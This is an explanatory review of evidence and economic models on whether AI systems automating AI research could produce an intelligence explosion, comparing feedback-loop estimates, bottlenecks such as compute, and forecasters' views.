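Most of the measured gains come from speed and from running many agents at once. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause by testing one setting at a time, which took about two hours instead of the two to three days it would normally have taken. At OpenAI, several teams that held regular sessions to help researchers with failing experiments saw attendance drop in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers who no longer wait for a colleague's help save time even if the agent's answer is no better than the colleague's.

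Consistency and memory also play a part, though nobody has measured their effect separately. Anthropic explains the four-year estimate for Claude's 800 fixes partly by how hard it is for people to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind. The company also had Claude review past changes to its code, and found that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website. Good engineers had written that code, and they would presumably have recognised some of the bugs if they had looked at the right line.

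There is less evidence of better judgement. In April, Anthropic attributed the acceleration it saw mainly to engineering, not to research judgement. Very little of what OpenAI's agents write is high-level planning. In the NanoGPT contest, agents favoured easy adjustments early on, while people more often changed the model's design in ways that would help other models too.

Anthropic's most direct test of judgement used 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude models were given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which was also given the outcome of the session, judged whether the proposal was better than the researcher's choice. Proposals from the best model of November 2025 were judged better 51% of the time, and those from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

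The improvement between models is informative, but the 64% is weak evidence of who has better judgement overall, because Anthropic had picked moments when the human chose badly. When it ran the same comparison on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, Mythos Preview would have the better idea in roughly two cases out of five. A researcher could still benefit from its suggestions if she can tell which ones are better than her own.

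## How fast would improvement run with all of this taken together?

Several recent models combine diminishing returns, scarce compute and the present usefulness of AI systems. Nearly all of them are used to test whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain acceleration. Their results differ widely, partly because some start with the AI systems of 2026, which help people do research, and others start on the day AI systems do all the research.

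### Once round the loop

Cunningham and colleagues follow a small improvement round the loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research finds better algorithms. Progress in efficiency keeps accelerating on its own if

$$r \times u \times v > 1.$$

Here $r$ is the returns to research, $u$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point of capability, and $v$ is how many points a given proportional increase in algorithmic efficiency adds. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score.

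They estimate $v$ from how models' scores rise with training compute, assuming that doubling efficiency helps as much as doubling compute. This gives about 6.5, so 1% more efficiency adds 0.065 points and a doubling adds 4.5. For $r$, they divide the growth in efficiency by the growth in research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and chips of the leading laboratories, which makes $r$ about 1. This estimate counts experimental compute as part of research effort, unlike estimates that count only researchers.

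There is almost no evidence on the value of $u$, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be. With $r$ at 1 and $v$ at 6.5, $u$ has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means one more point on the index would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have to get at least 15% more research done just by switching to the newer model.

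The present gain per point is probably lower than 15%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't yet established that AI made engineers any faster. If Anthropic's researchers now produce four times as much, as they estimated in the company's poll, their output has grown by an average factor of $4^{1/16}$ per point, or about 9%.

The product of the three factors is then about 0.56, which is too weak a feedback loop to sustain acceleration. But if staff and chips keep growing steadily, the same equations imply that efficiency will eventually grow 2.3 times as fast as it would without the feedback.

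### How far the estimate could move

The comparison between 9% and 15% is easy to reverse, as a few changes to the inputs show.

| Assumption | Gain per point needed | Gain per point estimated | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Researchers produce 2.5 times as much, Kwa's best guess | 15% | 6% | 0.37 |
| Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 42% | 9% | 0.21 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% | 1.2 |
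| The whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 of the 16 points | 15% | 19% | 1.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues list the estimates behind both alternative growth rates. The lower rate covers improvements in basic training at small scale, and the higher rate covers improvements to every part of model development. Nobody outside the laboratories can tell which rate is right, because the compute used to train models since 2024 is uncertain.

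The last row shows why an average over 16 points may be out of date. Going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 barely raised research productivity, while going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised it a good deal, so the gain per point has presumably been rising. But the fourfold figure is probably too high, and total research effort rises by less than people's output does.

One could also estimate $u$ from a laboratory's accounts. If the laboratory spends its money well, 1% more AI labour raises research effort by 1% times AI labour's share of spending. Older studies imply that one more point on the index is worth 15–30% more inference compute. For $u$ to reach 0.15, running AI researchers would have to take up half the research budget at the top of that range and all of it at the bottom. Those studies predate today's agents, so the calculation may be too pessimistic, but it suggests that a laboratory that still spends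 most of its money on staff and experiments is far from the threshold.

No company publishes that share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the portion of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That portion must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. The increase suggests that agents have become much more valuable to researchers. It also means that research effort is now growing faster than the calibration assumes, which lowers $r$ unless efficiency is also growing faster.

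In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They find no overwhelming evidence for any single bottleneck, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Spurts that stall

Even a loop above the threshold may not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will improve some parts of model development more than others, and they expect this to produce "growth spurts". Suppose a training run spends half its compute on each of two processes, and AI systems improve only one of them. By Amdahl's law, the whole run can become at most twice as efficient. At first, a 1% gain in the improved process makes the whole run 0.5% more efficient. Once that process is ten times as efficient, another 1% gain adds only 0.09%.

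Improvement can also reach a built-in limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed.

AI systems will probably help most where results are quick to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with new model designs, which take large training runs to test. The NanoGPT contest fits this, since agents mostly adjusted settings while people more often changed the design. A burst of progress limited to easily checked work could still transform mathematics or programming, but it might do little for the rest of the economy or for abilities such as learning efficiently in a new environment.

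*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold from a model with a delay between finding an improvement and using it in the next system. The model's key quantity works like the reproduction number of a disease. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. If the number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, a small gain can grow at most 2.25-fold a year, however many researchers or chips a laboratory adds. Near the threshold, growth is so slow that it would be hard to tell from ordinary progress. The number falls as easy ideas run out, and it can drop below 1 again.

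Burtsev also shows that several laboratories can pass the threshold together when none has passed it alone. If two identical laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own improvements, and improvements borrowed from the other add 0.5, the combined number is 1.1. Burtsev's scenarios use illustrative values rather than measured ones, but a calibration from one company's staff could miss this effect.

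### After AI takes over the research

Full automation strengthens the loop because research labour then grows in proportion to efficiency. This raises $u \times v$ from 0.56 to 1, unless a shortage of experimental compute keeps it lower. With the product at 1, the usual threshold for $r$ applies.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) simulates software progress after full automation, holding compute fixed and varying three inputs. The first is the immediate speed-up from automation, which multiplies the pace of software progress by 2 to 32. The second is the returns to research, which start between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2, and fall as software approaches its efficiency ceiling. The third is the distance to that ceiling, which allows software to become between $10^6$ and $10^{16}$ times as efficient.

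Davidson and Houlden count each tenfold gain as a year of progress, because better software and more compute have together improved AI about tenfold a year recently. They guess there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would take place in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Both estimates are conditional on full automation, and they say their results depend heavily on judgement.

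The ceiling has little effect on whether a simulation reaches three years of progress, which requires only a thousandfold gain, but a large effect on whether it reaches ten. If every power of ten between the lowest and highest ceiling were equally likely, 40% of the simulations would have a ceiling too low to reach ten years, whatever their returns. To set the upper part of this range, the researchers asked various people how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain. In a discussion of the paper, one of the researchers agreed that it was fair to criticize the range as much too narrow, with too little weight on very large explosions.

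The AI Futures Project, in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), tries to predict how full automation comes about instead of assuming it from the start. In the model, AI systems first automate coding, then research taste (the judgement of which experiments to run), and finally improve themselves without people. By the last stage, better coding adds little because experimental compute is scarce, so the fastest simulations depend on research taste. If AI systems get better at choosing experiments faster than good ideas get harder to find, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last. Otherwise, progress slows until more chips arrive. The simulations range from superintelligence within months of full automation to an intelligence explosion that fizzles out.

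The AI Futures Project's forecasts of when an intelligence explosion could start have moved a lot. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives about a year after coding is automated. In December 2025 the group put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because it expected AI to speed up research less before that point. A 2026 update moved the date slightly earlier. It counts coding as fully automated when AI is so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a further revision from November 2026 titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". A revised start date doesn't necessarily imply a faster or slower explosion, though a better estimate of how much AI speeds up research today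 would help in forecasting both the start date and the speed.

### The joint paper of September 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. It concludes from preliminary evidence that better software alone could cause one. The paper has 22 authors, who disagree about much else. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

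The paper first estimates the size of the AI workforce. If AI systems reached expert level and took no more compute to run than today's, one leading company's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands it employs. If efficiency kept improving at its current rate, that workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow as much. The paper then considers what could hold this workforce back.

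| Possible brake | Assessment by Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find | Probably wouldn't prevent an explosion, though the data are limited |
| Experimental compute | Mixed evidence; would prevent one if experiments must grow in proportion to training runs |
| Data | Varies by field; AI research can generate its own quick feedback, biology often can't |
| Tasks that are hard to automate | Needn't prevent one if automation spreads fast enough, but nobody has measured which tasks will remain |
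| Slow processes such as training runs | No direct evidence |

According to one projection, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace. In mathematics and programming, models avoid this limit by learning from their own checked attempts, but no one yet knows how far the method extends beyond those fields.

Their best-known figure is for the first row. If $r$ is between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slows progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The range for $r$ comes from historical estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three areas of AI research. Those estimates are uncertain. Tadepalli gives a range of 1.07 to 3.21 around the estimate of 1.89 for language models, and 0.73 to 2.09 around 1.26 for computer vision.

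Chan and colleagues, citing Cunningham and colleagues, accept that AI doesn't yet raise research productivity enough to start an explosion. But they think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, and they report tentative extrapolations in which AI completes research projects lasting months by mid-2028. They note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

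The range of signatories is evidence that serious researchers, some with inside knowledge of the laboratories, consider an explosion possible. The paper adds less independent evidence on returns to research, since Davidson and Eth are among its authors. It gives no probability of an explosion. It recommends that governments require companies to report, among other things, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. The calibration of $u$ lacks this spending breakdown.

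### Reasons to expect gradual growth

Economists who stress weak links expect AI progress to stay tied to whatever input grows most slowly. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example. Let $A$ be the quality of algorithms and $T$ the training compute, and let capability be

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T.$$

With $T$ at 10, raising $A$ from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. Raising $A$ further, to 1,000, adds nothing, because the laboratory lacks the compute that better algorithms need, so a million digital researchers on a fixed stock of chips would soon stop making progress. Gundlach and colleagues found that past gains from algorithms depended heavily on scale, but that may be only because laboratories with growing budgets had no reason to look for methods that suit a fixed budget.

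The supply of chips can keep growing if AI earns enough to pay for them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds this second loop, in which higher output pays for further research, and shows that the two loops reinforce each other. The financial loop moves only as fast as investment and construction, so a process that depended on it would look more like a boom lasting years than an explosion lasting months. It could also fail if productivity rises too slowly to pay for ever larger investments, or if local opposition blocks construction. Opponents of data centres got at least 20 American projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

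El Louadi (2025) makes a blunter objection in *Humanity in the Age of AI*: nobody has seen an intelligence explosion begin, because no system has ever shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement. He writes that experiments produce modest gains that level off after a cycle or two, and that people devised every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025. His claim about self-improvement still holds in the strict sense, since Anthropic rated none of its own AI research in August 2026 as free of human involvement.

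El Louadi's statistical evidence is much weaker. One of his charts shows performance improving smoothly, with no sign of acceleration, but he calculated the curve from the growth of compute and a known scaling rule, so it would have been smooth however the models performed. He also points out that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose, but gains have to shrink as scores approach 100%. His record ends in November 2025, before most of the measurements of AI's contribution to research. The absence of an explosion while people did most of the work is also weak evidence of what would happen once AI did most of it.

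Forecasters have been cautious too. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave a median of 8%. Clark's May 2026 estimate of a 60% chance by the end of 2028 is for a different event, an AI able to build its own successor. Such automation might or might not bring acceleration.

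### The same inputs in each model

The published results answer different questions, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

| Source | Part played by AI at the start | Returns to research | Main brake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Helps people | About 1 | AI adds too little to research effort | Below the threshold, but rising |
| Tadepalli | Does a growing share of tasks | 1.07 for efficiency | Too few digital researchers | Sustained acceleration in 49% of simulations |
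| Davidson and Houlden | Does everything | 0.4–3.6 | Ceiling on software | About 60% for over three years' progress in one |
| Chan and colleagues | Does everything | 1.2–1.9 | None in this calculation | Tenfold pace in about 1.5 years |

A simple calculation puts them on a common footing. Suppose software efficiency now grows tenfold every two years, a continuous rate $g$ of 1.15 a year, and full automation at once makes progress $s$ times as fast. In Jones's model with no duplicated effort, efficiency grows by a factor of $G$ in

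$$t = \frac{1 - G^{-(1-1/r)}}{(1-1/r)\,s\,g} \text{ years,}$$

or $\ln G/(sg)$ years if $r$ is exactly 1. The following times are for a thousandfold gain, which Davidson and Houlden would count as three years of recent progress.

| Returns to research | Twice today's pace at the start | 8 times | 32 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 19 years | 4.6 years | 14 months |
| 1 | 3 years | 9 months | 2 months |
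| 1.2 | 21 months | 5 months | 6 weeks |
| 1.9 | 11 months | 11 weeks | 20 days |
| 0.96, with two-thirds of the weight on experimental compute | 81 years | 20 years | 5 years |

The starting pace can matter as much as the returns, as in Eth and Davidson's examples. With an eightfold speedup at the start and returns of 1, three years' progress takes nine months. With a twofold speedup and returns of 1.2, the same progress takes 21 months.

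This also affects the joint paper's figure of a year and a half. If automation brought no initial jump, the pace would increase tenfold after about 20 months with returns of 1.9, and after 4.7 years with returns of 1.2. With returns of 1.2, it would take a year and a half only if automation first made progress about 2.6 times as fast. Without that jump, the software would also have to become a million times as efficient, which would reach the lowest ceiling in Davidson and Houlden's simulations.

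Cunningham and colleagues and the joint paper reach different results mainly because they start from different points. If AI did all the research, Cunningham and colleagues' calibration would put the loop almost exactly at the threshold. Tadepalli uses a different method and also gets a result close to the threshold, with efficiency growing only slightly faster than research effort. A modest change in the measured growth of efficiency would move either result well above or below the threshold.

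Experimental compute makes the largest difference. The last row uses the weight that Ho and Whitfill prefer in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which lengthens the time from months to decades. Even the eightfold start is hard to reach under that assumption, since it would take 512 times as much research labour. If experiments can shrink as algorithms improve, the row is far too pessimistic. Ho and Whitfill's estimates can therefore support an explosion or rule one out, depending on how much compute future experiments need.

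The times in the table don't account for a minimum generation time, the quantity that separates Ord's phases of growth. If every round took three months, a thousandfold gain within a year would require each of four rounds to make software 5.6 times as efficient. The gain in 20 days would then be impossible unless a single model could improve that much without a new training run.
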